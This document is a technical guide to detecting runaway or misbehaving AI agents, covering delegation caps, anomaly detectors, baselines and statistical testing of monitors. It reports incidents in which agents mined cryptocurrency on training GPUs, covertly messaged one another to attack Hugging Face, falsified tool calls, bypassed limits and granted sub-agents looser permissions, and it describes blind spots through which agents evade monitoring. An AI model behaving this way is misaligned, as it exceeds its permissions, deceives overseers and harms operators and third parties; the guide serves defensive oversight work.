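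A cap on the total number of agents in a job closes these gaps. As with turn limits, a sensible cap is slightly above the number used by the largest successful jobs of that kind. The software has to check the count and increase it in a single step. Otherwise, if a job has 39 of its 40 allowed agents and ten of them request a sub-agent at the same moment, the software may approve all ten.

In the Forcepoint demonstration described earlier, limits of this kind cut a research agent's tool calls from 500 to one. Forcepoint chose both the 500-call cap and the price of $0.02 a call. The endless subtopics came from a simulated lookup instead of a live website, and Forcepoint told SC Media that it hadn't yet seen a real case of this attack.

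Jyotika Singh, the researcher who ran the demonstration, also told SC Media that costs wouldn't rise linearly without the cap, because each call can return several new topics. Whether they do depends on how the agent works through the topics. Suppose each call uses up one topic and returns five. After 500 calls, the agent has 2,001 topics waiting, but it still makes calls at a steady rate if it takes them one at a time. Spending grows exponentially only if the agent starts a sub-agent for every topic, which makes *m* equal to 5.

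In either case, the number of topics waiting is a good early warning. In this example it reaches 41 after ten calls, whereas in healthy research it should level off and fall as the same topics keep coming up.

The agent that stopped after one call did almost no research, which is fine when the source is malicious. But a good review article can also mention dozens of related topics, and a cut-off triggered by one long list would stop legitimate work too. Letting the agent follow, say, the ten most relevant topics would limit the cost and still allow the research to continue.

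### How many agents are normal

Anthropic says about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This figure doesn't show how many of those agents had started others, since 30,000 agents could be 30,000 separate jobs or 3,000 delegation trees of ten agents each.

The number of live agents per job is therefore more informative than the total number or the number per person. A large total can be normal, and so can several agents per person. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers often run coding agents in several sessions at once. A runaway tree of 364 agents would add only 1.2% to a fleet of 30,000, but it would stand out immediately among jobs that normally have five.

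Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that an automated monitor at Anthropic checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A billion decisions across 30,000 live agents averages about 45 an hour per agent, whereas the accounting agent that ran up the $50,000 bill made over 15,000 calls in an hour. Decisions and calls aren't quite the same, but such a wide gap suggests measuring activity per live agent as well as the number of agents.

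Anthropic also reviews activity afterwards, partly to find behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. According to Mint, this second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them to people.

### Machines, credentials and scheduled jobs

The delegation tree contains only the agents that the company's software tracks. An agent with broad permissions can rent machines, create access keys or schedule programs to run later, and none of these would appear in the tree.

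| New item | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The cloud provider's activity log | The same setup deployed twice, or more machines than the job needs |
| Credential | The log of the system that issues keys | A key still in use after the run that created it has ended |
| Scheduled job | The scheduler's list of jobs | A job with no owner or end date that starts agents |
| Message between agents | Gateway, network and shared-storage logs | Contact between agents that have no reason to communicate |

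Scheduled jobs can multiply without any delegation. If an hourly job starts an agent that schedules another identical hourly job, the number of jobs doubles every hour and reaches 1,024 after ten hours. In the traces, each agent looks like the root of its own small task, with a depth of zero and no sub-agents.

The remedy is to tag everything an agent creates with its run's identifier, and to compare existing machines, keys and scheduled jobs with the list of live runs. If an item has no expiry date and its run has ended, somebody should find out why it still exists.

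An agent that copied itself would probably leave traces in several of these logs, such as a new machine, a new key and model calls that match no known run. If the copy ran its own model, it would make no calls to the provider and would appear only in the machine and network records.

#### The DN42 cloud bill

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes a single agent that ran up a large bill for cloud machines. DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May 2026, the agent, working for a user called JertLinc, asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the whole network. Members were discussing the request in their chat channel by 8:47 that morning, Pacific time, and by 10:24 one of them was uneasy about the plan. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received an AWS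 bill for $6,531.30, or about $272 an hour.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that the agent rented five large virtual machines for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. When deployment errors occurred, the agent redeployed the same template, and each attempt added duplicate machines and load balancers (which spread traffic across machines). No software estimated the cost or required approval first. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

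Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so these details are less certain than the bill. They are still plausible, because five machines running for 24 hours would have had to cost $54 an hour each to reach $6,531, far more than machines of that size normally cost. Duplicates would explain the difference, possibly together with charges for network traffic.

As a delegation tree, this was one agent with no sub-agents. But if Cross is right, a warning sign was visible from the second deployment, because it used the same template as the first. InfoQ's report on billing delays noted that AWS's activity log records new machines within minutes, so a count of machines per run could have raised an alert long before the bill arrived. A hard limit of five machines would have blocked the second deployment. Instead, strangers became worried within hours because of the agent's request, as they couldn't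 see its spending.

#### Alibaba's ROME model

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports an incident during the training of ROME, an Alibaba model built to work as an agent. ROME was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and software rewards successful attempts. When the firewall reported violations, the engineers at first treated them as an ordinary security incident, such as a configuration mistake or an outside attack.

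The violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious outgoing traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They also found that the agent had diverted some of the graphics processors provided for training to mining cryptocurrency, which raised operating costs. The agent had not been instructed to do any of this and did not need to do it to complete its tasks.

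The engineers identified the agent as the source only when they combined two separate sets of logs. Matching the logs by time is weaker evidence when many agents are running. If 50 agents each spend 10% of their time running code, at least one is running code 99.5% of the time, so almost any firewall alert will coincide with some agent's activity by chance. Matching the machine as well as the time largely solves this.

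Cryptocurrency mining keeps processors busy, as training does, so a chart of processor use could look normal while mining took capacity away from training. Training completed per processor-hour would be more likely to reveal the mining, just as cost per completed task reveals failures that total spending doesn't.

### Unexpected messages between agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on it with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

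The agents were taking part in a test of hacking skills for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Many of those that looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents eventually used an unsanctioned message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, an average of almost 60 each. Both the number of agents and the message rate rose well before the attack:

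| Date (UTC) | Activity on the message board |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The first message appears in the evening; within hours, over 50 agents have sent more than 1,000 messages |
| 10 July | More agents join after OpenAI launches another set |
| 11 July | The message rate peaks; about 700 agents take part in the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents' runs end early in the day |
| 13 July | Activity drops sharply towards the end of the day |

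The smaller details may be wrong because METR reconstructed the timestamps and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it says these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI's investigation was outside METR's scope, and the report doesn't establish when OpenAI first noticed the messages.

The usual tree measures would have helped little here. The number of agents on the board grew because OpenAI launched more of them and they found it, so this was coordination, not self-replication. One agent still sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. When METR examined 30 randomly chosen runs, 9 had received work that led back to that agent. The plausible range for a sample this small is about 15% to 50%, but even the lower figure would mean that a large group of agents took instructions from an agent that wasn't their parent, through links that no parent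 identifier recorded.

The agents were meant to be isolated, so any message between them was abnormal. A monitor could have raised an alert at the first message, more than two days before the attack, without waiting for the peak on 11 July. But nobody had set up the board as a messaging channel, so a monitor that watched only the official channels would have missed the messages. It would have had to watch every shared system where one agent could leave something for another to find.

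The agents' own records weren't entirely reliable either. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some tool calls, though only on a small scale. Logs that agents can't write to, such as network or model gateway logs, are a useful check.

### What to measure between agents

For agents that are allowed to communicate, AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends tracking five things:

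- how many messages the agents exchange
- how often each workflow runs
- how long agents take to respond
- how often errors occur between each pair of agents
- which agents communicate with which, and whether that changes

As with spending, AWS advises companies to collect a baseline before turning on alerts. It also suggests searching the logs on a schedule for agents that take instructions from unexpected sources and for groups of agents caught in loops. In the Hugging Face incident, even a daily search of the right logs would have given at least two chances to find the message board before the attack.

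The list of which agents communicate is probably the most useful of the five, because it doesn't need a statistical threshold. Forty kinds of agent form 780 possible pairs, and in most companies only a few dozen would have reason to exchange messages. A first message between any other pair deserves a look, even if total message volume is normal. The monitor should define pairs by kind of agent, such as "invoice agent and contract agent", because 1,200 individual runs form over 700,000 pairs and almost all would be new.

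A measured baseline can also include behaviour that should never have happened, and the monitor will then accept it. If a company had collected its baseline on 9 July, while the message board was already active, hundreds of messages an hour between isolated agents would have counted as normal. AWS recommends also comparing the observed connections with the documented design. For agents that are supposed to be isolated, that comparison should take priority over any statistics. Some detectors use the whole graph of agents, tools and messages, as in *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

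Agents may communicate heavily because their developers intended them to. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem and shared their findings in a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they worked a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97% of the performance gap they had been asked to close. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

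That comes to about 89 hours and $2,000 per agent, which would trigger almost any threshold based on ordinary coding jobs. The researchers had set up the forum for this purpose, so a monitor with a list of approved channels could have ignored the messages and checked only whether the agents were still making progress.

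## Combining signals into one monitor and testing it

The nine research agents in Anthropic's demonstration spent heavily and sent one another many messages, but they were making progress. A monitor that combined all three signals would probably have left them alone. But some ways of combining signals can hide real failures.

### Either alert, both alerts or a score

Suppose a spending threshold flags 60% of failing runs and 1% of healthy ones, while a loop detector flags 70% and 2%. If the two fire independently, the possible combinations perform like this:

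| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending alone | 60% | 1% |
| Loops alone | 70% | 2% |
| Either | 88% | 2.98% |
| Both | 42% | 0.02% |

Requiring both alerts almost eliminates false alarms, but the monitor then misses 58% of failures. These would include cheap loops, such as the nine-day conversation between two agents, and expensive runs that never repeat a step.

The two signals probably aren't independent either, because a hard bug makes a healthy agent spend more and rerun its tests more often. If half of the healthy runs above the spending threshold also triggered the loop detector, a monitor that requires both signals would flag 0.5% of healthy runs, 25 times as many as the table shows.

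Combining the signals into one score is a reasonable compromise. For each signal, the software finds the share of healthy runs of the same kind with a value at least as high, takes the base-10 logarithm of that share and drops the minus sign. It then adds up the results. A run in the top 5% for cost (1.3), the top 2% for repeated steps (1.7) and the top 1% for time since its last progress (2.0) scores 5.0. A run in the top 1% for cost but average on the other two scores 2.6. Setting the alert threshold from the scores of past healthy runs avoids having to assume that the signals are independent, because any correlation between them already affects those scores.

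Hard limits should stay outside the score. A run that has used up its budget should stop even if its other signals look good.

### Rules, trained detectors and models that read traces

A monitor can get its signals from fixed rules, from a detector trained on normal runs, or from a language model that reads the trace. These designs differ most in what they need before they can start and how quickly they can act:

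| Design | Catches | Cost | Explanation | Can it act during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Failures somebody has anticipated | Almost nothing | The rule that fired | Yes, before the next call |
| Trained detector | Unusual combinations of signals | Many healthy runs for training, then milliseconds per decision | A score | Only if its inputs exist before the run ends |
| Model reading traces | Reworded attempts and actions that don't fit the task | Seconds and thousands of tokens per check | A written reason, which may be wrong | Yes, if it checks at intervals |

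The cost of a model that reads traces depends mostly on how often it reads them. In the earlier 100-turn example, the agent produced 200,000 tokens of new text, so reading the trace once at the end costs $1 at $5 per million tokens. Rereading the whole trace so far after every tenth turn costs $5.50. Rereading it after every turn costs $50.50, which is as much as the run itself costs without caching.

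Most companies should start with rules and add a model that reviews only the runs the rules flag. A trained detector makes more sense for an agent that does the same job thousands of times, because training the detector takes that many examples of normal work.

### How LumiMAS works

The most detailed published test of a trained detector for groups of agents comes from Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, a paper presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026. One of their test systems is a travel planner in which three agents put together a seven-day itinerary. The monitor works in six steps:

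1. *Record events.* The software logs the start and end of the whole job and of each agent's part in it, along with every model call, tool call and error.
2. *Calculate operational features.* It summarises each agent's part as 35 numbers, including its duration, token counts, tool failures, consecutive repeated actions and ratio of input to output tokens.
3. *Convert the text.* It turns every model reply into an embedding of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar numbers.
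4. *Compress and rebuild.* An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the original. Solomon and colleagues trained one on the operational features of healthy runs and another on the embeddings. For the travel planner, these two reduce a whole run to 64 and 32 numbers, and a third autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild the resulting 96.
5. *Flag bad reconstructions.* The networks have practised only on healthy runs, so they should rebuild unusual ones badly. If the error exceeds a threshold, the software flags the run.
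6. *Classify the failure and find its source.* One language model reads the flagged log and either names a type of failure or calls the run benign. A second looks for the agent that first went wrong.

The error in step 5 is the average squared difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. Suppose only two features matter, tokens and duration, both measured as multiples of their normal values. A healthy run at 1.0 and 1.1, rebuilt as 1.0 and 1.0, has an error of (0² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.005. A stuck run at 6.0 and 5.0, rebuilt as 2.0 and 2.0, has an error of (4² + 3²)/2 = 12.5.

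Solomon and colleagues describe this as real-time detection because a decision takes well under a second. But some of the features, such as the length of an agent's final output, exist only after the agent has finished, so an agent that never finishes would never produce them. To catch such an agent, a developer would have to calculate the features at fixed intervals and also train the autoencoders on unfinished runs.

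### LumiMAS results by type of failure

For each system, Solomon and colleagues collected more than 2,000 healthy runs. They tested the detectors on 200 runs, half of them failures. They also tried a model as judge, giving GPT-4o, a model from 2024, each agent's input and output. Each cell below gives recall followed by the false-alarm rate, averaged over five training repeats, for systems built with the CrewAI framework and running on GPT-4o mini:

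| Failure | Operational features | Text | Combined | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request that makes the agent produce unreadable output and keep retrying | 100% / 40% | 95% / 23% | 100% / 24% | 98% / 49% |
| Website that leads the agent from link to link | 97% / 9% | 91% / 9% | 94% / 6% | 97% / 87% |
| False information in the request | 90% / 40% | 96% / 23% | 88% / 24% | 100% / 50% |
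| Hidden instruction that only one agent obeys | 58% / 40% | 68% / 23% | 64% / 24% | 73% / 48% |
| Poisoned database | 80% / 75% | 71% / 28% | 61% / 65% | 89% / 30% |
| Invented facts | 64% / 13% | 63% / 20% | 65% / 12% | 21% / 6% |
| Biased answers | 63% / 46% | 67% / 44% | 65% / 33% | 93% / 11% |

The failures in the first two rows are the closest to task loops. Operational features alone were enough to detect nearly all of them, which is encouraging for companies that don't want to store prompts. Adding the text reduced false alarms in the first row from 40% to 24% without reducing recall.

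Combining the signals doesn't always help. On the poisoned database, the combined detector gave 65% false alarms, compared with 28% for text alone, and had lower recall. The useful signal was in the text, and the operational features mostly added noise. Solomon and colleagues also tried merging the raw features before compressing them, instead of combining the two compressed versions. This raised recall to 82% and cut false alarms to 38% for the poisoned database, but raised false alarms from 12% to 33% for invented facts.

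Even a 24% false-alarm rate is far too high for direct use. A company with 1,000 healthy runs an hour would get about 240 false alarms in that time. One reason the rate is so high is that Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on a sample in which half the runs had failed. Failures are rare in real work, so a higher threshold would make more sense there. Their results don't show what the recall would be at a false-alarm rate of, say, 0.1%.

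The classifying model reduced false alarms by about 60% on average. It recognised 95% of benign runs but misclassified many attacks as invented facts. Its five failure types all involve misleading content or attacks, so it has no category for an agent stuck on a corrupted record. A version that could write its own labels was more flexible but gave similar failures different names, which makes them harder to count.

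The comparison with the judge is somewhat unfair, because the judge's instructions listed the same types of failure and didn't mention wasted turns or lack of progress. When Solomon and colleagues rebuilt the travel planner with another framework, LangGraph, the judge and the combined detector both caught every run with the retry failure, but the judge raised false alarms on 8% of healthy runs and the combined detector on 38%. The best design may therefore differ even between two versions of the same application, so a company has to test on its own agents.

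### SentinelAgent's interaction graph

Before deployment, the graph-based detector SentinelAgent maps the connections between agents and tools that the system's configuration allows. Each agent or tool is a node, and each message or tool call is an arrow between two nodes. A language model then drafts a list of normal and risky routes through the graph, which security experts correct.

While the agents work, the software adds actual messages and calls to the graph. Rules check whether each agent is allowed to use a tool, and specialised language models look for manipulated text. If a route resembles a known attack, the software rechecks every step with stricter settings. If it still finds nothing abnormal, a person decides. He and colleagues considered treating every unexpected route as an attack but rejected this because it would cause too many false alarms.

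This graph would suit the delegation failures described earlier, since a circular delegation or an unexpected message appears as an arrow. But the evidence is limited. He and colleagues tried the software on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose group of agents from Microsoft. The attacks involved forged replies, leaked calendar details and malicious code. Neither test included a loop or a runaway delegation tree, and the paper reports no recall or false-alarm rate. Even if the attacks were a random sample of real ones, four detections in four attempts would show only that recall is at least 47%, at 95% confidence.

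He and colleagues also contradict themselves about the email case. They write that the attacks took the same routes through the graph as legitimate emails, yet they list a deviation from the expected route among the clues. If the routes were the same, the content checks must have detected the attacks, and the graph was mainly useful for tracing them afterwards.

### Google's detector

Google Cloud sells a monitor that analyses agents' logs separately, so it doesn't slow the agents down. The first layer uses lightweight checks to pick out unusual sessions. A second layer gives a verdict on each of these sessions with a written explanation, and a third examines individual tool calls and how their arguments changed over the session. Findings appear in Google's security console.

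The categories fit runaway agents well because they include infinite loops, retries that alternate between two states, and excessive use of computing power, tokens or network bandwidth. Google Cloud's overview describes the analysis as "near real-time" but gives no recall, false-alarm rate or typical delay, so customers have to measure these themselves.

Each layer of a layered monitor can miss failures. If the first layer forwards 90% of failures to the second, and the second recognises 90% of those, overall recall is 81%. Improving the second layer can't recover failures the first has discarded, so a test should send some known failures directly to the second layer to show which layer is missing them.

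Users have to apply for access, and each agent must run on Google's runtime, use Google's Python development kit and have its logs stored in the United States. Google's software recognises eligible agents automatically but doesn't analyse them until someone turns the service on. Someone could easily see an agent on the list of monitored agents and wrongly assume that the service is checking it.

### What companies report from real use

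Few companies publish figures from monitors in daily use. Salesforce, which sells software for building customer-service and sales agents, has provided some of the clearest. Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, describe a system that reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts, without anyone reading customers' prompts. The figures for Anthropic are the ones Mint reported:

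| Monitor | Amount examined | Flagged or blocked | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 1.8 million prompts a day | Fewer than 30 alerts a day | Not given |
| Anthropic, before each action | Over a billion decisions in August | About 21,000 blocked | Not given |
| Anthropic, afterwards | Not given | About 100,000 transcripts a week, with about 50 sent to people | Not given |

None of these figures measures accuracy. A monitor that picked 30 prompts at random every day would also reduce 1.8 million prompts to 30 alerts. To judge Salesforce's system, a reader would need to know how many of the 30 alerts were real abuse and how much abuse the system missed.

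According to *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a set of notes that covers the talk, the Salesforce system also tracks different signals, namely how many tables and fields an agent accesses, how often it queries the database and how sensitive the data is. Alerts arrive 12 to 24 hours later. That delay may be acceptable for finding gradual data theft, but an agent spending at the accounting agent's rate would spend about $600,000 in 12 hours. Salesforce plans to move to real-time scoring and eventually to stop sessions automatically.

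The system compares each action with what is normal for the user, the agent and the customer organisation. A new project can change what the user asks for, what the agent does and what the organisation needs in the same week, so the three signals may not be independent. If they were, the claim in the notes that an anomaly on all three is nearly impossible by chance would be true, since three signals that each fire 1% of the time would coincide once in a million. But if each signal made the next one 50% likely, all three would fire 0.25% of the time, or 2,500 times as often.

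OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a model built to work for very long periods, because the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

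OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model launched a second coding agent with looser permissions than it needed. In another, the model tried to end every process it could on the machine after its commands stopped responding, but the attempt timed out.

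OpenAI gives no counts of sessions, alerts or false alarms. It says the first version was deliberately cautious and it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, which is encouraging, but any incident the monitor missed wouldn't have been recorded. The monitor looks for breaches of limits, so a company that wanted to catch an agent repeating harmless searches would also have to check whether the agent was making progress.

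### Are agents more predictable than people?

*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* argues that agents behave more predictably than people because their developers build them for narrow jobs. Separate baselines for each agent should then give fewer false alarms than baselines kept only for each user. The notes include no measurements comparing the two.

The argument is sound for some kinds of behaviour. An invoice agent has no reason to open the payroll table, so its first attempt is suspicious, whereas a person in the accounts department might have several good reasons to open it. The same goes for the tools an agent uses and the other agents it contacts.

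Spending is much less predictable, as the 30-fold gaps between runs on the same bug showed. Identical agents can also cost very different amounts because one gets harder work. People, however, seem more predictable when a monitor compares them with their own past, since most of the variation at JetBrains was between engineers.

The LumiMAS results are another reason for caution, because the detector flagged 24% of the travel planner's healthy runs, even though the planner is about as narrow as an agent system gets. The detector's threshold was unusually sensitive, so this is weak evidence that a fixed purpose doesn't guarantee regular behaviour.

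It therefore makes sense to compare each agent's use of tools, data and contacts with its own baseline, and its costs with a baseline for that kind of task. The choice of measure matters too. Salesforce's team tried scoring the complexity of database queries but found the score misleading, because agents write their own queries and some simply write complicated ones.

### Testing the monitor

A company can test a monitor in three stages, starting with old records and ending with live work.

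In the first stage, the test software replays past runs by sending their events to the monitor in the original order and at the original intervals. The monitor should use only the data available at each moment, so it can't use a billing record that arrived the next day to detect a failure at noon. The baseline should come from older runs than the ones in the test. Otherwise, the monitor will have already learned from the runs used to test it.

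Developers can test a monitor by replaying old records or, as OpenAI did, by running the tasks again. The events in an old record never change, which makes it easy to compare two versions of a monitor, but replaying them can't show what an agent would have done after a pause. A new run can show this, but OpenAI notes that the model won't necessarily misbehave the same way again. If the monitor raises no alert during a new run, it may have missed a failure, or there may have been none.

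The second stage is to inject faults into test runs:

| Fault | How to create it | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tool | Return an error for one record every time | Failures per tool |
| Hopeless search | Return an empty list for every query | Identical results |
| Endless list | Return the first page whatever the page number | Identical results |
| Conversation loop | Tell two agents to answer every message | Messages without a completed task |
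| Circular delegation | Tell sub-agents to pass on any task they can't finish | Matching tasks above them in the tree |
| Lost parent | Start a sub-agent without its parent identifier | Count of root spans |
| Gradual growth | Make each tool result 5% longer than the last | Cost compared with healthy runs at the same turn |

These tests need a separate environment with low hard limits, fake versions of paid tools, and credentials that don't work anywhere else. Otherwise, an injected fault might result in real charges.

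The test software should record when each fault started, so that testers can measure the detection delay in turns, minutes and dollars. If a search tool begins returning nothing after turn 12 and the alert comes at the end of turn 17, the delay is five turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the context, as in the earlier example, those five turns use 150,000 input tokens and cost 75 cents. The slowest detections deserve more attention than the average because they produce the largest bills.

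The test set should also include healthy runs that look like failures, such as an agent polling a slow job or working through a batch of similar files. A monitor that stops all batch work isn't ready for use, even if it catches every fault.

In the third stage, the monitor runs on live work and records its alerts without notifying anyone, while existing hard limits stay in place. Reviewers check whether each alert was right. They also need to look for missed failures. Reviewing the most expensive unflagged runs and those that didn't complete their tasks is more productive than random sampling. If one run in 1,000 fails, a random sample of 300 unflagged runs will contain no failures about 74% of the time, even if the monitor misses every failure.

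Silent running should last long enough to include every regular kind of work. For the invoice agent, this means at least one month-end, when volumes that would be unusual at other times are normal.

### How many tests are enough

If a monitor's true recall were 95%, the chance that it would catch 59 independent faults in a row is

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%.

If a monitor's true recall were 95%, the chance of it detecting 59 out of 59 abnormal runs would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A lower recall would make this even less likely. After 59 detections without a miss, a company can therefore claim a recall of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The same reasoning works for false alarms. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 healthy runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, also just under 5%.

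A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests. With no errors in 3,000 runs, the true error rate is probably below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The numbers rise if the monitor makes mistakes:

| Mistakes in the test | Faults needed to support 95% recall | Healthy runs needed to support a false-alarm rate under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | About 6,300 |

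The company should choose the number of tests in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if it keeps adding tests until the result looks good. If it changes the rules after a miss, it needs to test them with new faults, because catching the old ones shows only that it has fixed those particular cases.

The tests must also be independent. Fifty-nine runs with the same broken search tool are closer to one test than to 59. Spreading 59 faults across five kinds of loop gives about 12 of each, and detecting all 12 supports a claim of only at least 78% recall for that kind. To claim 95% for every kind, a company needs 59 varied faults of each.

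Healthy runs can also be too similar. A fleet that starts 1,000 runs an hour produces 3,000 in an afternoon, but those might include no month-end work, no provider outage and no new model. Sampling runs over several weeks is more realistic. Somebody also has to check that the runs were healthy, because an alarm raised by a real failure would otherwise be counted as false.

The 100% recall in the LumiMAS retry test came from 100 failing runs, enough to support a claim of 97% recall by this calculation. Training the detector five times didn't enlarge the sample, because every repeat used the same test set. The runs also came from one kind of crafted request, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector recognises retry loops in general.

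### Why injected faults can be too easy

The people who inject faults often know the monitor's rules. Someone who has written a rule against three identical calls will tend to test it with three identical calls. Injected faults also tend to start suddenly and have a single cause, whereas a real agent may work well for an hour, lose track of a detail when the software summarises its history, and then mix useful steps with useless ones.

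The LumiMAS results hint at this difference. The combined detector found about 65% each of the invented facts and the biased answers, which arose without an attack in systems designed to provoke them. It found 94% of the failures caused by the malicious website and all of the forced retries. But these types of failure differ too much for a clean comparison, and the detector did no better on the poisoned database, another injected fault, than on the invented facts and biased answers.

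Suppose half of a company's real failures resemble the faults it injects in tests, and the monitor catches all of those but only 40% of the rest. Its recall on real failures is then 70%, no matter how many injected-fault tests it has passed.

The best remedy is to collect real failures. OpenAI turned unwanted actions it had observed into new tests and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in deployment. A company that has had only a few incidents can create variations by changing the tool, the turn on which the fault starts and the amount of useful work before it. It also helps to have someone who hasn't read the monitor's rules create some of the faults, and to keep a few real incidents out of development for the final test.

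### Renewing the baseline

A well-tested monitor can become useless when the agents change. When Solomon and colleagues added a weather tool to the travel planner without retraining the detector, the false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. A new tool or model should therefore trigger an immediate check of the baseline, while a small wording change can probably wait for the next scheduled update.

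Retraining took about 1.1 hours on an ordinary processor in the experiments, but collecting healthy runs takes much longer. An agent that does ten runs an hour needs over eight days to produce 2,000, and a monthly invoice job will never produce that many. Salesforce allows new agents about 14 days before relying on their baselines. Until a baseline is ready, the monitor has to depend on fixed rules and hard limits.

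AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends rolling baseline updates, using a weekly window for agents that change often and a monthly or longer one for stable agents. These updates stop the monitor from continually flagging legitimate changes, but they also let a slow fault become part of the baseline. If an agent's costs rise by 5% a week, no single week looks unusual, but after 20 weeks the agent costs 2.65 times as much. Comparing each new baseline with a fixed one from a period that people have checked would reveal the rise.

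If the company leaves every flagged run out of the new baseline to keep faults out of it, the monitor will flag more healthy runs with each update. Suppose the threshold is the cost that 1% of healthy runs exceed. If the company removes those runs and recalculates, the new threshold flags 1.99% of healthy runs. After 12 monthly updates, it flags about 12%. To prevent this, the company needs to return flagged runs to the baseline once reviewers have found them healthy.

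For a change of model, a safer procedure is:

1. Keep the old baseline and all hard limits.
2. Choose about 50 past tasks with known correct results, and run them on both the old and the new model.
3. Compare the share of tasks completed, the cost of each, the number of repeated steps and the number of sub-agents.
4. If the new model costs more, find out why before accepting the increase. Longer answers may be worth paying for, while extra repeats probably aren't.
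5. Multiply the old typical costs by the measured change, and use the result as a temporary baseline.
6. Move a small share of live work to the new model, review its alerts, and build the permanent baseline from runs that people or reliable tests have confirmed as healthy.

Fifty tasks are enough for a fair estimate in step 5. With Smékal's spread of 1.34 between repeats, the measured change in typical cost would be accurate to within about 12% if the new model affects all tasks similarly. If easy tasks become cheaper and hard ones twice as expensive, each kind needs its own multiplier.

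## Choosing how sensitive the alerts should be

Testing measures a monitor's recall and false-alarm rate, but the people who answer its alerts mostly want to know what share of the alerts are real. That share, the monitor's precision, also depends on how often the agents fail.

### From false-alarm rate to precision

Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. Failures that the monitor flags make up a share *p* × *r* of all runs, and healthy runs that it flags by mistake make up (1 − *p*) × *f*. Therefore

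precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, 10 of which fail, and a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. On average, the monitor flags 9.5 of the failures and 99.9 of the 9,990 healthy runs. That makes about 109 alerts a day, of which only 9% are real. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 18 hours.

| False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Review time a day |
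|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109 | 9% | 18 hours |
| 0.1% | 19 | 49% | 3.2 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% | 1.7 hours |

The table assumes 95% recall at every false-alarm rate, which makes the lower rates look better than they would be. In practice, a stricter threshold misses more failures. But recall has little effect on precision. With a 1% false-alarm rate, even perfect recall would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

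The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the failure rate. If 5% of runs failed instead of 0.1%, 83% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. On a test set in which half the runs are failures, 99% would be real, so precision measured on such a set doesn't show how precise the monitor will be in live work. If a company fixes most of an agent's faults, a larger share of its alerts will be false, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

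Security engineers faced the same problem with intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small computer network that logs a million records a day and has two break-in attempts, each affecting about ten records. If ten records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are attacks. A detector that catches both and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day, so two thirds of its alerts are real. At 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alerts are real. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is how well a detector suppresses false alarms, rather than how well it recognises attacks.

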